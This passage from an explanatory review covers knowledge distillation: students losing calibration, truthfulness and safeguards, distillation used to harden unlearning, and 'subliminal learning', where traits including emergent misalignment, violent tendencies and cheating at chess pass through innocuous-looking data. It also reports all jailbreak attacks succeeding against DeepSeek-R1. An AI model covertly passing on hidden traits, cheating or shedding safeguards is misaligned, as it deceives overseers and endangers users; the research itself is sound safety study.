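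Wang's most striking example comes from models of computer code. Changes such as renaming a variable don't affect what a program does, so a reliable model should treat both versions alike. MetaCompress, a testing method, revealed differences in behaviour of up to 62% between teachers and students that accuracy tests had missed. Under adversarial attack, students' performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers'. At that extreme, an attack that lowered the teacher's score by 10 points would lower the student's by 38.5.

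A student may retain too much information about the private records its teacher trained on, even if it never sees them. Wang cites work in which distillation alone gave limited protection against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Students can also inherit a teacher's tendency to memorise examples, and the amount that leaks depends on the distillation loss.

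Wang proposes that developers write a "Distillation Loss Statement" giving the student's intended use, the properties that matter for it, the losses they measured, and why they accept those that remain. Wang doesn't argue that a student should keep everything. The proposal seems sensible, but the paper collects examples from many fields and doesn't estimate how common such losses are. Some of them may come from the student's small size rather than from distillation. Separating the two effects would require comparing the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

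### How sure a student is of its answers

A test score does not show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two students each get 76 questions out of 100 right. One reports 95% confidence in every answer, so it is overconfident by 19 points, and a user cannot tell from its confidence which 24 answers are wrong. The other reports 90% confidence in 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 20% in the remaining 20, of which 4 are right. A user who checks only those 20 will catch 16 of the 24 mistakes.

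Learning from a teacher's probabilities can improve calibration. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis in which the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, even if another teacher is more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, but not always the most accurate. A developer who chooses between students by accuracy alone could therefore pick the worse calibrated one.

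A model that acts as its own teacher while seeing the correct solution can pass on unwarranted certainty to the student. Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured this effect for two such methods in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026). The table gives results, in percent, before and after applying one of them. The last column is the chance that a correct answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one.

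| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31 → 49 | 90 → 97 | 59 → 48 | 31 → 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, using software tools | 65 → 68 | 97 → 100 | 32 → 32 | 40 → 9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 34 → 45 | 83 → 88 | 49 → 43 | 49 → 40 |
| Olmo-3-7B, using software tools | 54 → 68 | 91 → 98 | 37 → 31 | 35 → 50 |

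In all four of Zhang, Peng and colleagues' cases, distillation raised accuracy more than it raised confidence, so overconfidence shrank, slightly or substantially. It also shrank in all four with the other distillation method they tested. These results don't support their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The damage is in the last column, and only in some rows. After training, Qwen3-8B's reported confidence was almost total for nearly every tool-use answer, which made it almost useless for spotting mistakes.

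This overconfidence is also fixable. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had the student attempt each training problem several times, then replaced the confidence in the training target with the student's actual success rate. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, overconfidence fell from 32 points to about −1, while accuracy reached 71%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) goes further and uses on-policy distillation to pass on calibrated behaviour, with a stronger teacher correcting the student's estimates of how reliable its claims are. A student that knows less than its teacher should be less confident, so copying the teacher's confidence unchanged would still be a mistake.

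### Do students of the same teacher come out alike?

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, repeatedly distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. Twenty students that started from identical weights and trained on identical answers came out almost alike. Small random changes to the starting weights made students differ much more from one another and resemble the teacher less. A loss measured in one student may therefore be larger or smaller in another.

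A teacher can usually answer a question in several good ways, and a faithful student would vary its answers about as much. Cui and Pei say that standard distillation suppresses this variety because the student is trained on only one sampled answer to each question. But their evidence is mixed. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's in one experiment and slightly more in another. Training on one sample per question need not reduce variety, because the samples from many similar questions still reflect the teacher's range. Kim and Rush's translation students did vary much less than their teacher, but they were trained only on the teacher's top translation rather than a sampled one.

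Sampling more teacher answers seems to help. In linear regression, Cui and Pei prove that averaging k noisy teacher answers divides both the noise in the training targets and the variance between students by k. For the language models, going from one teacher answer per question to five raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Also weighting the answers by each model's variability raised it to 0.365.

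### Truthfulness, and an attempt to repair it

Few studies have directly measured factual recall before and after distillation, though the 2023 imitation experiments found that it fell after training on broad ChatGPT conversations. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used a related test, TruthfulQA, which covers questions that people often get wrong, such as where fortune cookies come from (San Francisco, not China). The paper also tested whether models prefer ethical statements to unethical ones.

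Their aim was to improve finished students without access to the original distillation data. They had three GPT-2 students of 120 to 760 million parameters, distilled from a teacher of 1.5 billion, and three Qwen students of 200 million to 1.2 billion, distilled from a teacher of 1.8 billion. The repair is a single update to the student's weights θ:

θ_repaired = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of a loss that favours good answers over bad ones. G measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the student's predictions on ordinary text, used in place of the missing distillation data. Dividing by G in effect steers the update towards changes that barely alter the student's other predictions. β sets the size of the update, and λ keeps the calculation stable.

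Scores for ethics improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and scores for truthfulness by 1.6% to 6.1%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. These gains are modest. For example, the largest GPT-2 student's truthfulness score moved from 6.29 to 5.99, on a log-odds scale where lower is better. Shubham and colleagues attribute the weaknesses to distillation, but they don't report the teachers' scores. Their study is therefore evidence that developers can improve a distilled model with little increase in perplexity, but not that distillation made it less truthful.

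### How safe were DeepSeek-R1's students?

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests all six of R1's students. Its benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and risky questions that a model should refuse, preferably with some responsible guidance. The benchmark partly reflects Chinese rules, with categories such as inciting separatism. The researchers compared each student with a chat-tuned model of the same family and size, then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. R1's own scores here are calculated from the paper's averages with and without R1.

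| Models | Refused | Responded responsibly | Gave a harmful reply | Recognised risky content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned relatives (average) | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% | 76.2% |
| R1's students (average) | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% | 74.0% |
| R1's students after safety training (average) | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% | 83.1% |
| R1 | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0.7% | 71.4% |

On average, the students refused slightly less often than their relatives, even though R1 refused more often than either group. Their share of responsible replies fell further, by 4.9 points. They also gave fewer harmful replies on average, closing half the gap to R1, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students gave them 1.3% and 0.9% of the time, while their relatives gave none.

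Bias was the clearest weak point. All six students were worse than their relatives at recognising discriminatory content, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 36%, compared with 62% for its relative. All six also refused discriminatory questions less often. Across all the multiple-choice questions, the three largest students scored 5 to 10 points below their relatives, but their teacher, R1, scored even lower. That part of the decline may come from copying the teacher's weakness rather than from a loss during distillation.

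The comparison by Zhang, Lei and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that distillation harms safety. DeepSeek made five of the six students from models without chat tuning, so those students never had the safety training given to the chat-tuned models they were compared with. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from the chat model it was compared with, and it handled risky questions better than that model did. Refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, responsible replies rose from 50.3% to 53.8%, and harmful replies fell by half to 3.5%. But the student was worse at recognising risky content and at refusing discriminatory questions.

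R1 didn't have strong safeguards to pass on. It rarely gave harmful replies to direct questions, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 attacks with harmful prompts succeeded. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that R1 responded harmfully to many unsafe prompts, and attributes this to a lack of extensive safety training. The paper reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3.

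### Do distilled models lack their teachers' safeguards?

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic stated that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Whether a student lacks them depends largely on its training data.

A student can lose its safety alignment when its training data contains no refusals, even if nothing in the data is harmful. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes training a student only on a medical model's safe answers, with no refusals or other safety signals. As its title indicates, the student's safety alignment broke down.

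*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden rule that made them refuse almost every prompt containing a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits could pick up substantially more. The paper concludes that whether a student learns behaviour that appears only under rare conditions depends heavily on the training loss and on whether the student sees the trigger. This may help explain why students can lose ordinary refusals, which are also responses to an uncommon kind of prompt. A developer who collects a closed model's answers to programming questions will see few refusals, and without the model's logits has no other way to learn when it would refuse.

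Students that do train on safety examples can become much safer. After training on the 50,000 examples from Zhang, Lei and colleagues, R1's students refused nearly as often as R1 had, and responded responsibly 15 points more often than before. Their reasoning scores fell only slightly, by at most 4.1 points on programming problems and 3.1 on MATH-500, and some scores on graduate-level science rose. The researchers built this data set themselves, so their result isn't evidence that R1's own refusals pass to a student. It does mean that distilled models have no inherent difficulty learning to refuse. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to choose the teacher carefully. In its mathematical model, a teacher that is good at telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones improves both the safety and the reliability that the student can reach.

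Anthropic's statement is therefore a fair description of what happens by default, but too strong as a general rule. How well it applies to the companies Anthropic accuses depends on whether they added refusals of their own, and none of these experiments tested a student of Claude. Some protections, such as a company's monitoring of accounts for misuse, can't pass to a student through text at all.

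### When the loss is useful

Developers sometimes want a student to lose an ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a skill, but they usually only suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the model into an untrained network after unlearning keeps much of the hidden skill from passing to the student.

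Their first experiment distinguishes what a model does from what it could easily be trained to do. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialised student, which matched the same teacher just as closely. When they fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialised student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

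A developer won't normally have a teacher that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers in which they had suppressed the skill with three standard unlearning methods. Distilling into a fresh student slowed relearning in every case, sometimes to nearly the rate of a model trained without the unwanted data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. One method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

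Training a fresh student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original model to destroy. More damage made the skill harder to recover but took more distillation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require someone to label all of it.

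The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The model then relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.9% on average, and some other methods balanced safety and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

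The benefit also depends on where the student starts. The bilingual model kept its hidden Korean ability after being trained to imitate a teacher that had no Korean ability, and a student built on an ordinary pretrained model would probably keep its own unwanted skills too. Most of today's reasoning students, including those distilled from R1, start from such models.

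## How can a teacher's trait pass through data unrelated to it?

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody meant to teach it, from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known example, a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, mostly in small open models, and proposed competing explanations.

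### The experiment

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe a typical version:

1. A researcher gives a model a hidden instruction to love an animal, such as "You absolutely love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers. A prompt might give 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483 and ask for up to ten more, of at most three digits each.
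3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except a correctly formatted list.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. This copy is the student.
5. The researcher asks the student 50 questions about its favourite animal.

The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, named them in 2.9%.

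Numbers can have meanings too, so a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by having another model flag any list with a possible link to cats, including character codes that spell "cat". The students still acquired the preference. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of the teacher's examples into a model's prompt, and the model couldn't identify the preferred animal. The preference appeared only when they trained the model on the examples.

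Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces, and when they gave the teacher the trait by fine-tuning rather than by instruction. They also used misaligned teachers. Researchers had already found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. A student can acquire this broader malice from harmless-looking text. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies passed between models through training data that contained no mention of violence.

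Misalignment seems to pass to students less completely than a preference for a favourite animal. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned, but they behaved that way less often than their teachers. When one misaligned model wrote the replies and a different one acted as the teacher, the student's misalignment followed the teacher's pattern.

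### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect usually disappears when the teacher and student are different models. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that favored cats. The student of the same size named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. None of the other students gained even one percentage point.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which starts from a teacher and student with identical weights. Let d be the small change that training makes to the teacher's weights. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent, of size η, to reduce the squared difference,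 its weights change by

Δ = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so no input can make the student's step point away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs for that input.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, and training raised both of the teacher's weights by 1, so d = (1, 1). On an input where J = (1, −2), Jd is −1 and the student's step is proportional to (−1, 2). The first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product of (−1, 2) with d is −1 + 2 = 1, which is positive, so the student still moves towards the teacher overall.

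Moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't by itself give the student the trait. The argument also requires that d came from one small gradient step on a loss that measures the trait, such as −log p for the answer "owl". Then d points in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, so a student step with a positive component along d reduces it too.

The guarantee fails for a student with a different starting point, because that student has its own derivative matrix, K. Even if the two models' outputs differed only by Jd, the inner product would be proportional to (Kd) · (Jd), which can be negative. With d = (1, 1), J = (1, 2) and K = (1, −2), it is −1 × 3 = −3, and the student moves away from the teacher's change. In real networks, the outputs also differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait. A given weight also has a different function in each network, so even adding d to the student's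 weights probably wouldn't produce the trait.

Even when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the argument covers only one small step of plain gradient descent, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Real training takes many steps, and the optimisers used for language models rescale each weight's update, which can change the sign of the inner product.

### Learning digits from noise

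Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the digit outputs, but the spare outputs also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers.

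The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. During training, it never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. Yet it classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' student also recognised 3s without having seen one, but it had learned from the probabilities its teacher gave to "3".

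Kitkana and Arora used this network to test whether the one-step argument holds over many steps. At each step, they compared the student's update with the one that would most improve its digit recognition. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the helpful component from those updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. In this network, the student therefore learned digits from small helpful components that added up over many steps.

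Li, Ying and colleagues tested which parts of the set-up matter, using a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, all weights trained | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the shared layers trained | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the spare outputs' own weights trained | 8.4% |
| Different start, all weights trained | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

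The student learns almost entirely through the layers that the digit outputs and spare outputs share. Training on noise also worked better than training on real digit images. Li, Ying and colleagues explain that noise activates a wider range of the network's features, so the student picks up more of the teacher's change. They found a similar pattern with a language model teacher that favored cats. Its students named cats in 90.8% of their answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after training on gibberish and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions.

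### What the numbers contain

The derivation does not directly cover the most common version of the owl experiment, because a hidden instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights. There is no d, unless some small change in the weights would have the same effect as the instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give an argument for this case that starts from the data. If s* is the teacher's instruction and s is any other, the average loss of the original model on the teacher's replies, when it has instruction s, is

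L(s) = H + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

As in the ordinary distillation loss, the entropy H is fixed and only the KL divergence can change. Under mild conditions, s* is the only instruction that makes the divergence zero. With enough replies, the lists of numbers therefore identify the instruction that produced them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts even recovered the favourite animal from some sets of numbers that had not given a student the preference. The information is evidently in the data, but this doesn't explain how ordinary training on the numbers makes a student prefer cats.

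Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A language model may have more than 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions to represent them, so the directions for unrelated tokens overlap. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "owl" and "087". Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls would then output "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to output "owl".

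This would explain why the effect is specific to one model, since another model's tokens overlap differently. But Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that students still acquired the trait when the training data contained no entangled tokens. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, although shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears. Blank and colleagues add that the student of a cat-loving teacher never names "cat" as its least favourite animal, which it might do if training had only made the word more likely.

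Schrodi and colleagues instead pointed to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Excluding these positions from the training loss mostly removed the effect. This makes sense, because a token that any teacher would have written carries no information about which teacher wrote it. But the finding only locates the signal, without explaining why learning an owl-loving teacher's choice between two numbers should affect the student's answers about animals.

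Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed the favourite animal that models reported without using a teacher. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers, estimated how far each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, and left selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, even when the models' training differed only in random seed or data order. This preliminary result suggests that every number pushes a model slightly towards some animals and away from others, and that the teacher's role is to bias which numbers appear in the data.

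Hadley and Gultepe tested whether these links between numbers and animals are accidents of a model's weights or reflect something it learned about the world. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the links if they were meaningful, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried only one way of adding noise, but the result is consistent with the need for teacher and student to share a starting point, since two separately trained models would not have the same accidental links.

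### A steering vector learned from numbers

Blank and colleagues' explanation, published in June 2026, is the most detailed so far. It concerns steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They define two, writing h for the original model's activations in some layer and h′ for the trained student's:

v_teacher = average over prompts x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

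v_student = average over prompts x of [ h′(neutral instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

The teacher vector is the average effect of the instruction on the model, and the student vector is the average effect of training. If the student learns to behave as though it had the instruction, the two vectors should point the same way. Blank and colleagues found that they became closely aligned over the first 1,000 training steps, while for students trained on ordinary numbers the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

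On this account, the cat vector makes the model talk about cats and, for no meaningful reason, also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed numbers. The student is trained to reproduce those numbers, and learning the vector is an effective way to do so, but it also makes the student talk about cats. In a student built on a different model, the cat vector would change the numbers differently, so learning it would not help the student reproduce the teacher's numbers. In one test, adding the teacher vector to the original model improved its predictions of the teacher's numbers by about a third as much as giving it the whole instruction did.

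Blank and colleagues then tried removing and adding each vector. The last column gives their results when they fine-tuned the teacher to prefer cats instead of instructing it to.

| Test | Instructed teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost no preference | Students acquire no preference |
| Add the teacher vector to the original model while it writes numbers | Students acquire the preference | Students acquire half the usual preference |
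| Remove the student vector from the trained student | Over half the preference disappears | Over 80% disappears |
| Add the student vector to the original model | The preference appears | 58% of the student's preference appears |

Similar tests gave similar results for code and for ordinary text that the teacher had paraphrased.

The account also predicts which traits will pass. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often the original model named each one when they added its teacher vector with how often a student named it after training on numbers. The correlation was 0.75. Adding the vector had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Peacocks were an exception. Their vector was strong, but the student showed no preference for them after the usual two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

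The removal tests are stronger evidence than this correlation, because an animal that the instruction strongly evokes would probably both steer the model well and pass easily to students, whatever the mechanism. Blank and colleagues also trained students on numbers from models steered with random vectors. The students learned those vectors too, without any obvious change in character, so a vector doesn't need to have a meaning to pass to students.

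### Where a single vector falls short

Blank and colleagues don't claim to explain the whole effect, since a Qwen student kept some of its preference for cats after they removed the student vector. Their account also doesn't cover the digit network. When they let training change only the constants added in each layer, which is all a steering vector could do, the network stayed near 10% accuracy. They also can't fully explain why the effect in language models depends on the optimiser and on low-rank training.

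Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with theirs more directly. They compared students of teachers given an instruction with students of teachers steered by a vector. Training changed the steered teachers' students much as adding the vector would have, most strongly at the layer where the researchers had added it to the teacher. The instructed teachers' students showed no such change, although their preferences had shifted as much or more. Hadley and Gultepe then trained only a single vector, which worked better than LoRA on numbers from a steered teacher but failed on numbers from an instructed one.

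Part of the conflict may come from how the two groups defined their vectors. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", not from the instruction to love cats, so a student of an instructed teacher could have learned a different vector. They also trained their single vector in only one layer, while Blank and colleagues added or removed theirs in every layer in several tests. But an instruction affects a model differently at every layer and token, and one vector may summarize that poorly in some models. A constant vector also can't easily explain why, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect weakened or vanished when the student had a different system prompt in testing than in training.

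In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four traits that are more complex than a favourite animal and harder to convey. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's answers explain.

| Trait | Student's training data | Before | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (R²) | Word lists and answers to general requests | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
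| Counting letters | Answers to general requests | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Numbers | Not reported | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat against a chess program | Numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The random network is the most surprising case because its outputs follow an arbitrary rule that the student can't have encountered in pretraining. A linear formula fitted to the correct answers reaches an R² of only 0.27, so the student had learned part of the more complicated rule. In the French test, students never switched to French for male names or for prompts without names, so they had learned the condition along with the behaviour.

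Dubiński and colleagues tried to reproduce the first two abilities by training a steering vector directly on the tasks. On the random network, the vector matched the student's score of 0.39 for whole-number inputs like those in its training. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, but it got nothing right for counts above ten, which were outside its training range, while the student got 11.1% of those right. The student had therefore learned something broader than one vector in one layer could reproduce.

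These successes required favourable conditions. In the random-network, chess and main French tests, the students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. In the random-network test, a student trained on sampled text alone learned the format of the answers but had an R² of zero. The French behaviour did pass through sampled numbers, peaking at 17%, but only with 50 times as much data.

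### Green instead of emerald

Most experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own favourite. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what happens to the alternatives. For each teacher's trait z and each possible answer z′, they calculated

average over questions of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

where the two probabilities are the student's after and before training. They did this for sets of 30 colours, animals or cities, across five models and several kinds of training data.

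A teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 56.4% an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of the same colour. Gains are measured as ratios, so a rare answer can gain a lot and still be rare, but Zhao and Zhong say the finding also holds for the students' final probabilities.

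Related traits seem to compete as training goes on. After 50 steps of training on numbers from a teacher that favored vermilion, a student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts. By the end, red had gained 10.9 nats relative to a control student, which made it more than 50,000 times as probable. Scarlet had gained 6.2 nats, but vermilion only 0.2, which made it about 1.2 times as probable. An experiment that tested only for vermilion would have found almost no effect, so some traits that seem not to pass may be showing up in the student as closely related ones.

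Zhao and Zhong compared ways of predicting these gains. The best predictors used the teacher's instruction vector. Adding it to the untrained model gave predictions that correlated with the students' actual gains at 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for measures based on entangled tokens. This favours the steering-vector account, at least for simple preferences. But the evidence is correlational, and it doesn't explain why red should beat vermilion.

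### From numbers to pictures

Amjith and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a trait learned from numbers can affect how a model handles pictures. Their teacher and students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes text and pictures. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures, such as clouds, as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the shift averaged 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of other animals or colours.

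The researchers then used the students inside Qwen-Image, an image generator that relies on the same model to interpret prompts. For the prompt "A spotted animal.", a leopard student raised the share of leopards by 9.4 percentage points compared with the original model. For "My favorite cute creature.", cat students raised the share of cats by 8.9 points. Students that had acquired a preference for a colour or an art style had almost no effect on the pictures.

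A single vector, the average change in a student's activations, explains much of this. When Amjith and colleagues added it to every token in the original model, that model's picture representations shifted about twice as far as the student's had. For cats, it also changed the generated pictures about as much as the students did. They suggest that colours fail to appear in the pictures because the generator takes a dress's colour mainly from the word "dress", so a small shift spread over the whole prompt has little effect. But adding a colour student's vector to that word alone, at eight times its strength, didn't produce the colour either. The vector may still have been too weak, or it may have pointed in a direction the generator doesn't use for colour.

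The students seem to pick up the topic more reliably than the teacher's feelings about it. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of one that loved it. None of the proposed mechanisms explains why dislike passed to students for crimson but not for cats.

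## When does hidden transfer occur, and can it be detected?

Most experiments on subliminal learning in open language models use LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. In June 2026, Todd Nief and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on using LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked the student about its favourite animal. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. Qwen's default prompt begins "You are Qwen", and one alternative began "You are ChatGPT".

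The untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows how often the students did, in percent.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 17.9 |
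| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With matching prompts in training and testing, the preference peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. With different prompts, most of the effect vanished. The scores of 15% to 20% in the third row barely change with rank, so they probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt itself more than the training.

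Nief and colleagues traced the dependence on the prompt to particular words. Most of the students' preference for cats or eagles returned when they switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, but little returned when they switched it on everywhere else. The student had evidently tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example. Consistent with this, Hu, Koyejo and Potts gave the student more constant text by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing. The effect grew stronger, and it appeared in two Llama models that had barely shown it before.

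### Low ranks, weight penalties and more data

Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for every rank. In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that this choice had produced the peak, because low ranks need much larger learning rates than high ones. They reproduced the rise and fall with one shared rate, but when they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose for all four animals they tried. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time.

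For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, leaving out students whose answers had become incoherent. A developer would more likely choose the learning rate at which the student best predicts held-out data. With rates chosen that way, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but it was low at every rank for owls and dogs. The main results therefore show the most each rank can transfer, which may be far more than it transfers in ordinary use.

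Rank limits how a model can change, so it is a form of regularisation, the general name for measures that hold training back from fitting its data too freely. Feng and colleagues tried other forms too. One was a weight penalty that shrinks every trained number θ slightly after each update:

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ

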